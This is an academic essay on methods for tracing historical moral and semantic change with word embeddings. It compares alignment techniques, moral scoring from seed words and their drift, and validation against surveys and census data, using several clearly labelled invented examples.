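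Dynamic embeddings make the link explicit. They learn the vectors of all periods together and penalise a word for moving far from one period to the next. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Word Embeddings for Evolving Semantic Discovery*, choose the vectors that minimise a sum whose two main parts are

Σ ‖Y(t) − U(t)U(t)ᵀ‖² + τ Σ ‖U(t) − U(t−1)‖²

Y(t) is the PPMI table for period t, and U(t) contains the word vectors. The first part measures how badly the vectors reproduce the table, and the second measures how far the vectors move between periods. When τ is 0, each period is fitted separately. As τ grows, each word's vectors approach a single vector for all periods.

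Two other models apply the same idea probabilistically. They treat a word's vector as a random walk, so the vector in each period is the previous period's vector plus a small random step. *Dynamic Bernoulli Embeddings for Language Evolution* (Rudolph and Blei, 2017) lets the word vectors drift but keeps one context vector per word for all periods. *Dynamic Word Embeddings* (Bamler and Mandt, 2017) lets both kinds of vector drift.

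These links help most when each period contains little text. The State of the Union addresses contain only about a million words over two centuries. For word pairs that Bamler and Mandt expected to be related, separately trained vectors showed a similarity of about zero, while their model recovered readable trends. The gain can be modest. In a test on United States Senate speeches from 1858 to 2009, Rudolph and Blei found that their model gave words held out of training a probability about 3 per cent higher than separately trained vectors did.

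The penalty has a cost for historians, because it treats every abrupt change as unlikely. Suppose writers approve of a practice until the 1850s and condemn it from the 1860s on, so that its moral score drops from +0.40 to −0.40 in one step. In this invented example, a smoothed series x replaces the observed scores y by minimising

Σ (y_t − x_t)² + 2 Σ (x_t − x_{t−1})²

If the series is long, the error halves with each decade further from the break:

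| | 1830s | 1840s | 1850s | 1860s | 1870s | 1880s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Smoothed score | +0.33 | +0.27 | +0.13 | −0.13 | −0.27 | −0.33 |

The largest drop between two decades is now 0.27 instead of 0.80. Approval also seems to fade decades before anyone changed their mind, so a historian might credit an early reform campaign with a change that a later war or law caused. Bamler and Mandt acknowledge that the version of their model that uses the whole series "may diffuse information into the past". Their other version avoids this problem by using only earlier texts, but an abrupt change would tend to appear late.

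In the two probabilistic models, the amount of smoothing depends on the amount of text. Each occurrence of a word helps offset the penalty, so a common word can still move sharply between periods while a rare one hardly moves. Words for specific virtues and vices are often rare, so they would be among the most heavily smoothed. Yao and colleagues point out that if a word is missing from a period, a suitable τ places it close to its positions before and after. That may be a sensible guess about its meaning, but a moral score computed from it would contain no evidence about that period.

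Smoothing doesn't hide every brief change. In New York Times articles, the vector for "apple" in Yao and colleagues' model jumped from fruit towards technology in 1994, when Apple replaced its chief executive, and then returned to fruit for several years. Still, a smooth curve is poor evidence that a model is accurate. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) notes that Bamler and Mandt's vectors did better on Google Books in that they were smoother, but a model that penalises jumps will produce smooth curves however abruptly the language changed.

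### Freezing a compass

*Training Temporal Word Embeddings with a Compass* (Di Carlo, Bianchi and Palmonari, 2019) presents a method that keeps periods comparable without linking each one to the next. The compass method first trains both of word2vec's sets of vectors, one for words and one for their neighbours, on the whole corpus. It then freezes one set and retrains the other separately on each period. Because every period trains against the same frozen vectors, the results share one coordinate system.

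The researchers tested the compass method on newspaper questions such as which word in 1987 corresponds to "clinton" in 1997 (the answer is "reagan"). A correct word at the top of the list scored 1, one in second place scored 1/2, and so on. On a small New York Times collection, for questions whose answer differed from the word given, the compass averaged 0.39 and vectors aligned by rotation averaged 0.09. On a collection about 13 times larger, the scores were 0.37 and 0.35. The compass therefore outperformed rotation on the small collection mainly because text was scarce.

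On the larger collection, the compass was less accurate than aligned vectors at naming American presidents (88 per cent compared with 99 per cent), mostly because it gave the same name for both years when the president had changed. A study of moral change that used the compass could likewise underestimate a real change.

The compass preserved more of the differences between years than Rudolph and Blei's dynamic model. Di Carlo and colleagues tested how well each model could date sentences from nine years of machine-learning papers, where random guessing would give the correct year a probability of 11 per cent. The models' average log probabilities for the correct year correspond to about 17 per cent for the compass and 11 per cent for Rudolph and Blei's model. Rudolph and Blei's model had been better at predicting missing words, although that measure depends partly on the length of the vectors.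 A model can therefore predict text well while smoothing away almost all the differences between years.

### When a shared context word changes

Temporal referencing, the compass and Rudolph and Blei's model all assume that the shared words keep their meanings. Di Carlo and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of "clinton", which appeared near "president" and "administration" in some periods and not others, while those two words kept their meanings. The assumption is less safe for moral vocabulary, because moral words often occur near other moral words, some of which have changed a great deal in meaning.

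One of them is "discrimination", which could once be a compliment for good judgment and now usually means unjust treatment. Suppose a researcher uses temporal referencing to study attitudes to connoisseurs, and "discrimination" makes up a fifth of the neighbours of "connoisseur" in the 1850s. "Discrimination" should have a moral value of +0.6 in the 1850s and −0.6 in the 1950s. All the numbers here are invented. For simplicity, a word's score is the average value of its neighbours, and all the other neighbours have a value of zero.

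The correct score for connoisseur_1850 is 0.2 × 0.6, or +0.12. But "discrimination" has only one context vector for the whole corpus. If three quarters of its occurrences are modern, its shared value is

0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−0.6) = −0.30

and the measured score for connoisseur_1850 is 0.2 × (−0.30), or −0.06. If writers of the 1950s praise connoisseurs equally often but use "discernment", whose value stays at +0.6, connoisseur_1950 correctly scores +0.12. The curve rises from −0.06 to +0.12, and writers seem to have overcome a dislike of connoisseurs that they never had.

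In real training, the same error occurs through the product w · c. Because c is shared, the program pushes connoisseur_1850 in the same direction as modern words that occur near "discrimination", such as "segregation". The error can also hide a real difference. If "employer" occurred near "discrimination" equally often in both decades, first in praise and then in accusations, both versions of the word would score −0.06.

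Separately trained vectors avoid this error because each decade has its own context vectors. Bamler and Mandt's model and Yao's also let context vectors change over time, but smoothing limits how fast. With temporal referencing, a researcher can give suspect context words, like the target, a separate version for each decade, or delete them and check whether the target's score changes. It is safest to rename only a few, because the words that remain shared keep the decades' vectors comparable.

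### Choosing a method for a moral study

| Method | What has to stay stable | Main risk | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training and rotation | most of the vocabulary | false movement, especially of rare words | large corpora and many words |
| Temporal referencing | context words | moral neighbours that changed meaning | a short list of chosen words |
| Dynamic embeddings | each word from one period to the next | an abrupt change spread over decades | small corpora and gradual change |
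| Compass | the words with frozen vectors | changed neighbours, and a bias towards no change | many words with little text per period |

Temporal referencing is a reasonable first choice for a moral study of a few chosen words, with rotation as a check. Temporal referencing doesn't force change to be gradual, and the researcher can inspect the context words it depends on. If the two methods disagree about a word, the first thing to check is the words around it in the original sentences.

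Rotation is still the usual choice. *DHPLT* (2026), a multilingual collection of dated texts and vectors, calls it the standard technique and uses it to align three periods since 2011. In *Dynamics of Meaning*, Jayatilleke and de Silva (2026) found that rotation tracked neighbours more stably than comparing tables of similarities in Sinhala texts from the thirteenth to the twentieth century. They had fewer than 65,000 words and only 210 anchor words, and they did not test any method that trains all periods in one space.

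In 2019, Montariol and Allauzen tested models on a New York Times corpus cut down to as little as 20,000 words a year. The two probabilistic dynamic models performed much better than incremental training on these small samples, but at first they were poor at detecting extreme changes. Results improved when training started from vectors learned on a large modern corpus and worked backwards in time. This approach is risky for moral history because "discrimination" would start the 1850s with a vector already associated with injustice, and a handful of old sentences might not be enough to change it.

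## Moral scores from word vectors, and seed words that drift

Xie and colleagues use each decade's vectors to score a word's moral relevance, then its moral polarity, and then how well it fits each of the ten categories in the Moral Foundations Dictionary. Later studies of English have reused this method.

The dictionary has no list of neutral words, so the researchers took theirs from a modern survey in which people rated how pleasant or unpleasant they found almost 14,000 English words. They used words rated near the middle of the scale as examples of morally irrelevant words.

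### From distances to probabilities

Xie and colleagues tried several classifiers. Their curves for single words come from the simplest, the centroid model, which averages the vectors of each category's seed words and converts a word's distances from these averages into probabilities:

p(c | w) = exp(−|v − m_c|) / Σ exp(−|v − m_k|)

Here v is the vector of word w, m_c is the average for category c, and the sum runs over all the categories the word could belong to.

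In an invented two-dimensional example, the virtue seeds average (1.2, 0.7) and the vice seeds average (1.2, −0.7). All the moral seeds together average (1.2, 0), and the neutral seeds average (0, 0). "Slavery" is at (1.2, −0.5).

| Score | Distances of "slavery" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moral relevance | 0.5 from the moral average, 1.3 from the neutral one | 69% relevant |
| Moral polarity | 0.2 from the vice average, 1.2 from the virtue one | 73% vice |

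The ten categories work the same way, each with its own average. If "slavery" were 0.2 from the average for harm and 1.2 from each of the other nine, harm would be by far the closest category but would get a probability of only 23 per cent.

These percentages therefore don't measure how strongly writers felt, or even how sure the classifier is. With two categories, the logarithm of the odds is just the difference between the two distances:

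log [p(c) / p(k)] = |v − m_k| − |v − m_c|

Two sides of a triangle can't differ by more than the length of the third, so this number can't exceed the distance between the two averages. If the averages are 0.1 apart, no word can score above 52.5 per cent. Real scores stay close to 50 per cent. The scale on Xie and colleagues' graph for "gay" is marked from −0.05 to +0.05, which corresponds to probabilities between about 49 and 51 per cent. A word that crosses from "irrelevant" to "relevant" on such a graph has ended up slightly closer to one average than to the other.

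### Agreement with present-day judgments

The test of classifying each seed word from the others gave these results for the centroid model with Google Books, as percentages of seed words classified correctly:

| | Relevance | Polarity | Ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 1990s | 84 | 90 | 59 |
| Average of all decades, 1800–1999 | 82 | 89 | 64 |

Accuracy varied little between decades, with standard deviations of one or two percentage points. More elaborate classifiers did about as well. The last column shows that the ten categories were harder to tell apart in the 1990s than on average, which is odd because a dictionary from 2009 should suit the 1990s better than any earlier decade. One possible reason is that rare seed words have no usable vectors in early decades, which leaves an easier set to classify. Whatever the reason, high accuracy in an early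 decade doesn't show that the dictionary suits that decade.

Xie and colleagues also compared the polarity scores with the modern pleasantness ratings and found a correlation of 0.43. A perfect match would be surprising, since some pleasant things, such as dessert, aren't virtuous, but the ratings account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in the scores.

Their other comparison used a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of people in 40 countries, which asked whether each of eight topics, including abortion and homosexuality, was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. For each topic, the researchers compared the share of "not a moral issue" answers with its predicted irrelevance in the 1990s, and the share of "acceptable" answers with its predicted positive polarity. They found that both pairs visibly corresponded.

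This is encouraging but weak evidence. With only eight topics, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Accepting something is also different from praising it, since many people accept divorce without thinking it a virtue. And because the survey dates from 2013, it can show at most that the scores rank topics sensibly at the end of the period, not that a curve starting in 1800 has the right shape.

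### Slavery, democracy and the most-changed nouns

In Google Books, "democracy" moves towards the positive pole over the two centuries and comes to fit the category of fairness. "Slavery" moves towards the negative pole, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. Xie and colleagues point out that both curves agree with known history.

"Slavery" is the better candidate for moral change because its main meaning has stayed the same. Webster's 1828 dictionary already defines it as bondage and the entire subjection of one person to the will of another. The timing of the drop in its score is weaker evidence of moral change than it seems, because writers in the 1860s often mentioned slavery alongside war and death, and such words would lower its score even in books by people who defended slavery.

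"Democracy" is a less clear case. Webster defined it in 1828 as government in which the people hold power collectively or make the laws themselves, and gave Athens as the example. By the late twentieth century, the word usually meant elected governments and votes for all adults. A writer of 1820 who feared rule by an assembled crowd and a writer of 1990 who approved of parliaments may not have disagreed.

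The moral relevance of "gay" rose significantly over the two centuries, and the researchers attribute its curve to the word's new meaning. Its moral polarity had no significant trend (p = 0.23), so the curve is not evidence that writers came to think better or worse of what "gay" named.

Xie and colleagues also looked for changing scores among words they hadn't chosen in advance. They took the 10,000 most frequent nouns, fitted a straight line to each noun's scores over the 20 decades, and listed those with the steepest slopes. The lists include "abortion", "propaganda" and "wage", and old dictionaries suggest that all three changed meaning.

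Webster's 1828 dictionary defines "abortion" first as the act of miscarrying, and also gives a figurative sense, anything that fails before it matures. As the word came to mean mainly the deliberate ending of a pregnancy, more of its uses concerned an act that people argued about, so its score could have changed even if nobody's opinion of that act did. Public argument about abortion also grew in the twentieth century, so the curve probably mixes both kinds of change.

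The meaning of "propaganda" has changed more. The 1913 edition of Webster's dictionary defines it as a committee of cardinals in charge of Catholic missions, and then as any organisation or plan for spreading a doctrine. Neither definition implies deceit, which is now central to the word. A falling score would be weak evidence of how people judged missionary work or lying.

The explanation for "wage" is probably grammatical, since the word can be a verb or a noun. In Webster's 1828 dictionary, the verb's meanings include staking something on a contest and carrying on a war, while payment for work is defined under "wages". Each spelling has only one vector, so "to wage war" and "a minimum wage" contribute to the same score, and limiting the list to words that can be nouns doesn't separate them. If "wage" came to appear less often near words about battles and more often near words about trade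 unions, its moral score would change even if people's views of war and pay stayed the same.

A word's score changes most when its neighbours change most, and few things change a word's neighbours as much as a new sense. Ranking thousands of words by slope therefore puts words that have changed meaning at the top. Xie and colleagues leave the question of how moral change interacts with changes in meaning to future research.

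The same problem affects their broadest result, that nouns people now rate as abstract gained moral relevance faster than concrete ones. This could mean that people moralise abstract ideas more readily, but later work by some of the same researchers supports a different explanation. *Evolution of moral semantics through metaphorization* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that words acquire moral senses by metaphor from physical ones. The neighbours of "discrimination", for example, included "distinguishing" and "traits" in the 1820s, and later "unfair" and "prejudice". A word with this history is abstract today because it gained a moral sense, so abstractness and rising moral relevance would go together even if no one's values changed.

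### When the seed words change

Because Xie and colleagues compute each score within a single decade, rotation error cannot create their curves, but changes in the seed words can. This is clearer if one rewrites the log odds in an equivalent form:

log [p(c) / p(k)] = (v − m̄) · (m_c − m_k) / D

Here m̄ is the midpoint between the two averages, and D is the mean of the word's distances from them. If the seeds drift, they can move the midpoint, turn the axis between the averages or make it longer. Each of these alters a word's score even if the word's own vector stays where it was.

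Suppose the words for vices become harsher over a century while the words for virtues stay the same. The table gives invented positions along the axis, where D is about 1.

| | Virtue average | Vice average | Midpoint | Word | Log odds of virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Late | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.02 |

The word's vector hasn't moved, but its moral score changes from slightly bad to slightly good. Many other words near the middle of the scale would change in the same way, and a historian could mistake this for a century of growing tolerance.

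There is some evidence that vice words have drifted in this way. Ramezani and colleagues studied words from a second, larger version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary and found 375 whose moral relevance had risen by clearly more than the average. They used modern pleasantness ratings to compare each word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after its main change. The neighbours of vice words became significantly less pleasant, while those of virtue words showed no significant change. For example, "molestation" was close to "annoy" and "detain" before the 1860s and to "intimidation" by the 1890s. A harm category that includes this word would have been milder in 1820 than it is now.

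The figure of 375 is less reliable than the examples. Ramezani and colleagues compared the words from every decade with averages from the 1990s, so their scores do depend on alignment. Alignment errors usually push an old vector further from both the moral and the neutral average, which brings its score closer to 50 per cent. Suppose a moral word is 0.8 from the moral average and 1.0 from the neutral one, which gives it a relevance of 55.0 per cent. An error of 0.6 at right angles to both directions increases the distances to 1.00 and 1.17, and the relevance falls to 54.1 per cent. A word that was always moral would then seem to have become more moral over time. Rare words have noisier early vectors, so their false rise would be larger and could put them above the average.

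Removing one seed at a time and classifying it does not detect this kind of drift. The test checks whether a seed is still closer to the other seeds with the same label than to those with the opposite label. The seeds in the table above would pass even more easily in the late period, because the two groups are further apart. The test also assumes that the labels from 2009 are correct. The dictionary lists stems such as "rebel*" as violations of authority. Writers who admired rebels would still mention them alongside riots and sedition, so the test would count "rebel" as correctly classified as a vice.

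Some of the dictionary's words had a different meaning in the past. It lists "nonconformist" among the violations of authority, but in Victorian England a Nonconformist was usually a Protestant who belonged to a church other than the Church of England. The more books about chapels and their ministers the corpus contained, the more they would pull the average for subversion towards religion.

Neutral seed words can drift too. Hellrich, Buechel and Hahn (2019), in *Modeling Word Emotion in Historical Language*, asked two doctoral students who specialised in nineteenth-century texts to rate 100 common English words as someone living in the 1830s would have. For the 97 words that also had modern ratings, the correlation between the old and new pleasantness ratings was 0.66. On a scale from 1 to 9, "strange" has a modern rating of 4.7, which is close to neutral, but the students gave it 2.0 for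 the 1830s because they had in mind older senses related to foreignness. If "neutral" words were once unpleasant, the moral vice words of that time would have differed less from them.

Xie and colleagues ran a control for their analysis of abstractness, but it could not have detected drifting seed words. They shuffled each word's finished scores 1,000 times and showed that the effects disappeared. This rules out effects that don't depend on the order of the scores in time. Seed drift causes a false trend over time, which shuffling would remove just as it would remove a real one.

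### Many seeds or a few stable ones

The obvious remedy is to use only seed words whose meaning has not changed. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, the study that traced words like "worldly" over 150 years, used about 20 seed words that its researchers considered stable. Hellrich and colleagues tested this remedy by using COHA vectors to predict their experts' ratings for the 1830s. They tried three prediction methods and compared 19 of the stable seed words with about 1,000 ordinary modern ones, giving both sets their present-day ratings. The table gives the correlations between predicted and expert ratings, averaged over pleasantness, excitement and sense of control.

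| Method | SVD, 1,000 seeds | SVD, 19 seeds | Skip-gram, 1,000 seeds | Skip-gram, 19 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nearest seeds | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Average of all seeds, weighted by similarity | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Spreading ratings through a network of similar words | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The large set did better in all six comparisons, though the difference was statistically significant only for the last method with skip-gram. All six comparisons used the same 100 test words, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate experiments would be.

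The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the seed words' stability from the effect of their number. When Hellrich and colleagues repeated it with present-day text and ratings, where drift is no issue, the best result was 0.56 with the large set and 0.33 with the small one. So 19 words are too few even when the language hasn't changed, and a large set of stable words might still do better than a large set of ordinary ones. In practice, throwing out most of the seeds to avoid drift can do more harm than the drift. No method did well on the 1830s, however. A correlation of 0.35 means that the predictions account for about an eighth of the variation in the experts' ratings.

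Seed lists can have problems other than instability. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers had reused seeds from earlier bias research, often without checking that they suited the new texts. One published list of unpleasant words includes "divorce", "poverty" and "jail". Using such a list to study how attitudes to divorce or poverty changed would assume in advance that both are unpleasant.

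Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre of books than in another. They took six published lists of words for women and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words in online book reviews. The lists gave consistent results for romance novels, but for history and biography the results varied so much that the scholar's conclusion would depend on which list they picked. Since this can happen between genres from the same years, it can also happen between texts from different centuries.

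How the seeds are paired also matters. Some methods build an axis from pairs of opposites such as "richest" and "poorest", assuming that the differences within the pairs all point in roughly the same direction. Antoniak and Mimno tested this by shuffling the partners. Shuffling weakened the common direction for words about men and women, as expected, but strengthened it for words about social class. They also found that an axis works less well when its two sets of seeds have similar vectors (the correlation was −0.67 for randomly generated sets). This is a risk for virtues and vices, because "loyalty" and "betrayal" occur in many of the same stories. A reproduction of the study by van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, supported most of its results.

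Later moral research has adopted some safeguards. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023), which covers the 1830s to the 1990s, kept only seed words that had vectors in every period. This prevents trends caused by words joining or leaving the list, as when a rare seed becomes common enough to have a vector. The remaining words can still change meaning, however. "Indifference" is one of the seeds for lack of concern, but Webster's 1828 entry lists impartiality and freedom from prejudice before unconcern, so the word could be used to praise a judge for hearing a case fairly.

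Leach and colleagues also repeated their analysis with words for the moral foundation of care and got similar results. A second list helps guard against the peculiarities of the first, but it helps less against drift when both lists reflect modern usage, as these do.

### Period lists, missing seeds and placebo axes

A list made for each period would deal with drift most directly. Researchers could start from dated entries in historical dictionaries, which would also recover words of praise and blame that people have since forgotten. Ramezani and colleagues found 1,722 moral words in the *Historical Thesaurus of English* that the modern dictionary lacks. Experts could then rate the candidates, as Hellrich's did, though with only two raters and 100 words. But separate lists make periods harder to compare, because a difference in scores could come from differences between the lists. A sensible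 compromise is to use a core of words whose moral sense historical dictionaries record in every period, with separate period lists as a check.

An easier test is to drop one seed at a time and recalculate the scores of the words under study. The London court study *AETAS* did this for its axis from punishment to mercy. In the 1900s, "justice" scored −0.14 on the full axis and stayed on the punitive side whichever seed was dropped. It was also on the punitive side, at −0.24, on an axis built from pairs of opposites such as "clemency" and "execution". The score of "poverty" varied more, so any conclusion about poverty depends more on the choice of seeds.

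How much this test can reveal depends on the length of the list. If m is the average of n seeds, removing seed s moves the average by

(m − s) / (n − 1)

With seven seeds on each side, as in *AETAS*, dropping one moves that side's average by a sixth of the distance between the average and the dropped word. With 100 seeds, it moves by only a ninety-ninth of that distance, so the scores would look stable almost regardless of which words were on the list. The test is useful for finding a single bad seed in a short list. If a whole group of seeds drifted together, for example because religious words lost their force, dropping them one by one would show very little, and it would be better to drop the whole group.

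Researchers should also exclude a word from the seeds when they score that word. "Charity", the word in *AETAS* that stood out against the placebo axes of random words, is one of the seven mercy seeds. Even if all 14 seed vectors were unrelated, at right angles to one another, each mercy seed would score 1/√14, or about 0.27, on the axis it helped to define. The placebo result is therefore weak evidence of charity's closeness to mercy. "Charity" is also a poor seed because its vector moved by 0.50 between the 1750s and the 1900s, one of the largest movements in the study.

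A fairer test uses words from outside the list. In the 1900s, seven other words for mercy, including "pardon" and "merciful", averaged 0.07 on the axis, while twelve other words for punishment, including "gaol" and "conviction", averaged −0.13. The axis therefore separated mercy from punishment in that decade. Repeating the test in every period would show whether the axis also separated them in the 1750s. The held-out words should be checked as carefully as the seeds, because "grace", another of the mercy words, can also mean a virtue, a prayer or a title for a duke.

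None of these tests would detect the error in the earlier example, where a century seemed to grow more tolerant only because the vice words became harsher and everything else appeared to improve. To detect that, a researcher can compute the average score of several thousand ordinary words in each decade and subtract it from the score of the word under study. If the score for "slavery" falls while the average stays level, the change is specific to "slavery". If both rise, the seed words are the first thing to check.

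## Checks against surveys, censuses and historical records

A moral score can pass every test of its seed words, frequencies and sampling and still fail to track what people thought. To check this, researchers need evidence from outside the texts being scored. Surveys are the most direct source, but regular polling only began in the 1930s. Censuses go back further but don't record opinions.

### Surveys of people today

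Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, such as foods, sports and first names, on scales from 0 to 100 for gender, race and social class. For example, respondents rated how feminine or masculine a steak is. The researchers then built an axis for each scale from pairs of opposite words and compared each item's position on the axis with its average rating. The table gives the correlations for gender and race in four sets of word vectors.

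| Text | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Web pages | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Google Books, 2000–2012 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

For class, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.60. The last row, Google Books, matters most for history because it is the only source that covers earlier centuries. Its correlation for race was 0.17, which is not significantly different from zero with 59 words. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that this correlation is low because technical books contain few racial associations, and because converting the text to lower case left only four pairs of opposites for race instead of six. They used Google Books to study the history of gender and class, but not of race.

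They also argue that changes in the mix of books should affect word vectors less than word counts, because different kinds of text gave similar associations. Their results support this for gender but hardly for race, where the correlation depended heavily on which text was used.

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, widened the test to 17 dimensions of meaning. They had 247 people rate 57 kinds of person, such as "judge", "thug" and "toddler", and added ratings from three earlier surveys. Across 12 sets of vectors and many ways of building an axis, the average correlation with the ratings was 0.32. The choice of dimension affected the correlation more than the choice of vectors or axis. The correlation was strong for gender and weak for race, mainly because the kinds of person on the list differed more in perceived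 gender than in perceived race.

One of the 17 dimensions runs from "bad, awful" to "good, nice", which is close to moral polarity. It was easier to measure than the dimension from passive to active. With the best settings for each dimension, the vectors ranked two kinds of person in the same order as the survey about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. They almost always agreed with the survey about people at the extremes of a scale, but were much less reliable near the middle.

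The scores are least accurate near the middle of the scale, which is a problem for studies of moral change because a practice that people slowly come to condemn may spend decades there. Joseph and Morgan used a survey to choose the best settings for the present, but historians have no such survey for 1850.

Agreement across words in one year, as in Xie and colleagues' comparison with the Pew survey, doesn't show that the scores track change over time. Suppose "murder" and "charity" are 0.80 apart on a moral axis in every decade, while attitudes to "divorce" shift by 0.05. Scores from word vectors could reflect the large gap but not the small shift, and their correlation with a survey would still be close to 1.

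### Jobs and word associations since 1910

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, looked for checks that go further back. They used vectors from COHA for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s and scored the names of occupations by

bias(w) = |w − m| − |w − f|

Here w is the occupation's vector, and m and f are the average vectors of 20 words for men and 20 words for women. A positive score means the occupation is closer to the words for women. The study compared these scores with the percentage of women minus the percentage of men in each occupation, using data from the United States census.

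For 66 occupations in 2015, the census figures explained 50 per cent of the variation in scores from Google News vectors. For the historical vectors, they explained between 12 per cent (1990s) and 29 per cent (1930s). The average score also moved towards women between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women entered more of these occupations.

Garg and colleagues' regressions cast doubt on their own conclusion that a given score corresponds to about the same share of women in any decade. In those regressions, an occupation with equal numbers of men and women would score −0.049 in the 1950s and −0.028 in the 1990s. Across occupations in the 1950s, a difference of that size corresponded to a difference of about 40 percentage points in women's share. Someone who used the score to estimate women's share of an occupation could therefore infer a large increase when the share had not changed.

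The shift may reflect a change in attitudes beyond the change in jobs, or something that affects all words, such as the growing frequency of "she" and "woman". The census can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it records jobs, not attitudes. If more women become doctors, novelists will write "she" about doctors more often, and "doctor" will move towards the words for women even in novels by people who resent the change. "Divorce" could also shift without a change in attitudes as more characters in novels get divorced.

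Another result suggests that an exact match with the census isn't desirable. For 44 occupations, Garg and colleagues had ratings of how strongly people today associate each job with men or women. These ratings explained 65 per cent of the variation in the Google News scores, compared with 45 per cent for the census. In a regression with both, only the ratings remained significant. This is encouraging for measuring stereotypes, but the result comes from present-day text.

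The results for personality traits were weaker. People had rated 230 adjectives, such as "headstrong" and "fickle", as typical of men or women in 1977 and again in 1990. According to the article, these ratings explained at least 9.5 per cent of the variation in the vectors from the same period, but a table in its appendix gives 6.2 per cent for one of the two comparisons. Traits are closer to moral judgments than jobs are, so these figures are more relevant to moral scores than the census results are.

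### Why two trends agree

A graph in which a text score and a survey rise together looks convincing, but almost any two series that rise for a century will correlate. Suppose each consists of a steady trend and random noise:

x_t = a + bt + e_t

y_t = c + dt + u_t

Two series that both trend over time will correlate with each other even if their noise is unrelated. Their correlation will be roughly the product of each one's correlation with time, so if both correlate with time at 0.95, they will correlate with each other at about 0.90.

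Comparing the changes from one decade to the next removes the trend:

x_t − x_{t−1} = b + (e_t − e_{t−1})

The constant b does not change a correlation, so only the departures from the trend affect it. In this invented example, a word's moral score and the percentage of homes with a telephone both rise over ten decades.

| Decade | Moral score × 100 | Change | Homes with a telephone (%) | Change |
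|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 10 | | 40 | |
| 1910s | 13 | 3 | 43 | 3 |
| 1920s | 14 | 1 | 46 | 3 |
| 1930s | 16 | 2 | 47 | 1 |
| 1940s | 19 | 3 | 48 | 1 |
| 1950s | 20 | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 1960s | 22 | 2 | 53 | 3 |
| 1970s | 25 | 3 | 55 | 2 |
| 1980s | 26 | 1 | 56 | 1 |
| 1990s | 28 | 2 | 58 | 2 |

The moral score and the number of telephones correlate at 0.99 when their levels are compared, but the changes in them correlate at exactly 0, which shows that telephones have nothing to do with the moral score.

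Correlating the changes between decades is a strict test, however. Ten decades give only nine changes, so the correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study would fail to find a significant one about three times out of four. Each change also includes the errors from both decades. A strong correlation between changes is therefore good evidence that a measure works, but the measure may still be sound if the correlation is weak.

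Researchers can get more evidence from a short series in two ways. They can compare the changes in many words between the same two dates, which removes any trend the words share. They can also use a dated event to predict when a score should change, in which direction, and which other scores should stay the same.

### Change compared with change

Garg and colleagues ran a test of the first kind using surveys of Princeton students, who chose the traits they considered typical of various ethnic groups. For 12 traits, including "deceitful", "loyal" and "sly", the researchers had the percentage of students who applied the trait to Chinese people in 1933 and in 1969. They compared the change in this percentage with the change in how close the trait's vector was to the vectors of Chinese surnames. The correlation was 0.69 (p = 0.014).

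This is the best evidence among these checks that vectors can track a change in judgment. Several of the traits are moral ones, and the test can't succeed just because both series have a trend. Surnames are also good labels, since ethnic terms such as "Oriental" have themselves changed in tone. But with only 12 traits, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The students were also a narrow group, and the population with these surnames changed as immigration from Asia grew after 1965.

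The evidence from dated events is less clear. Garg and colleagues scored a larger set of adjectives for their association with women and found that the pattern of scores changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s, which they connect to the women's movement. When they repeated the analysis with SVD vectors from the same texts, the largest change came between the 1970s and the 1980s. The changes from the 1940s to the 1950s and from the 1950s to the 1960s were also larger than the change from the 1960s to the 1970s. The women's movement could explain a break in either the 1970s or the 1980s, so the prediction was hard to disprove.

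Japan's defeat in 1945 provides a more precise date for comparison. Reforms under the American-led occupation soon gave women the vote and legal equality. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* scored how closely home, work and politics were associated with women in each year, and tested whether the trend in these scores changed in 1945. The table gives the yearly change in the score, multiplied by 10,000.

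| Domain | 1900–1944 | 1946–1998 | Difference between the trends | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | −0.84 | +0.51 | 1.35 | 0.092 |
| Work | −1.70 | +1.57 | 3.26 | less than 0.001 |
| Politics | −2.74 | +2.26 | 5.00 | less than 0.001 |

The results fit the prediction, since the reforms concerned work and politics more than the home. But the contrast with the home is less certain than the p-values suggest. If the errors in the three series are independent, the difference for work exceeds the difference for the home by less than two standard errors, and the difference for politics exceeds it by nearly three.

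The reforms also can't explain why work and politics had become less associated with women before the war. The researchers suggest that censorship and surveillance silenced feminist writers. They also suggest that the government promoted nationalist and military publications, in which words like "nation" occurred mostly near words for men. In that case, the score would have fallen because of what publishers printed, even if readers' attitudes stayed the same.

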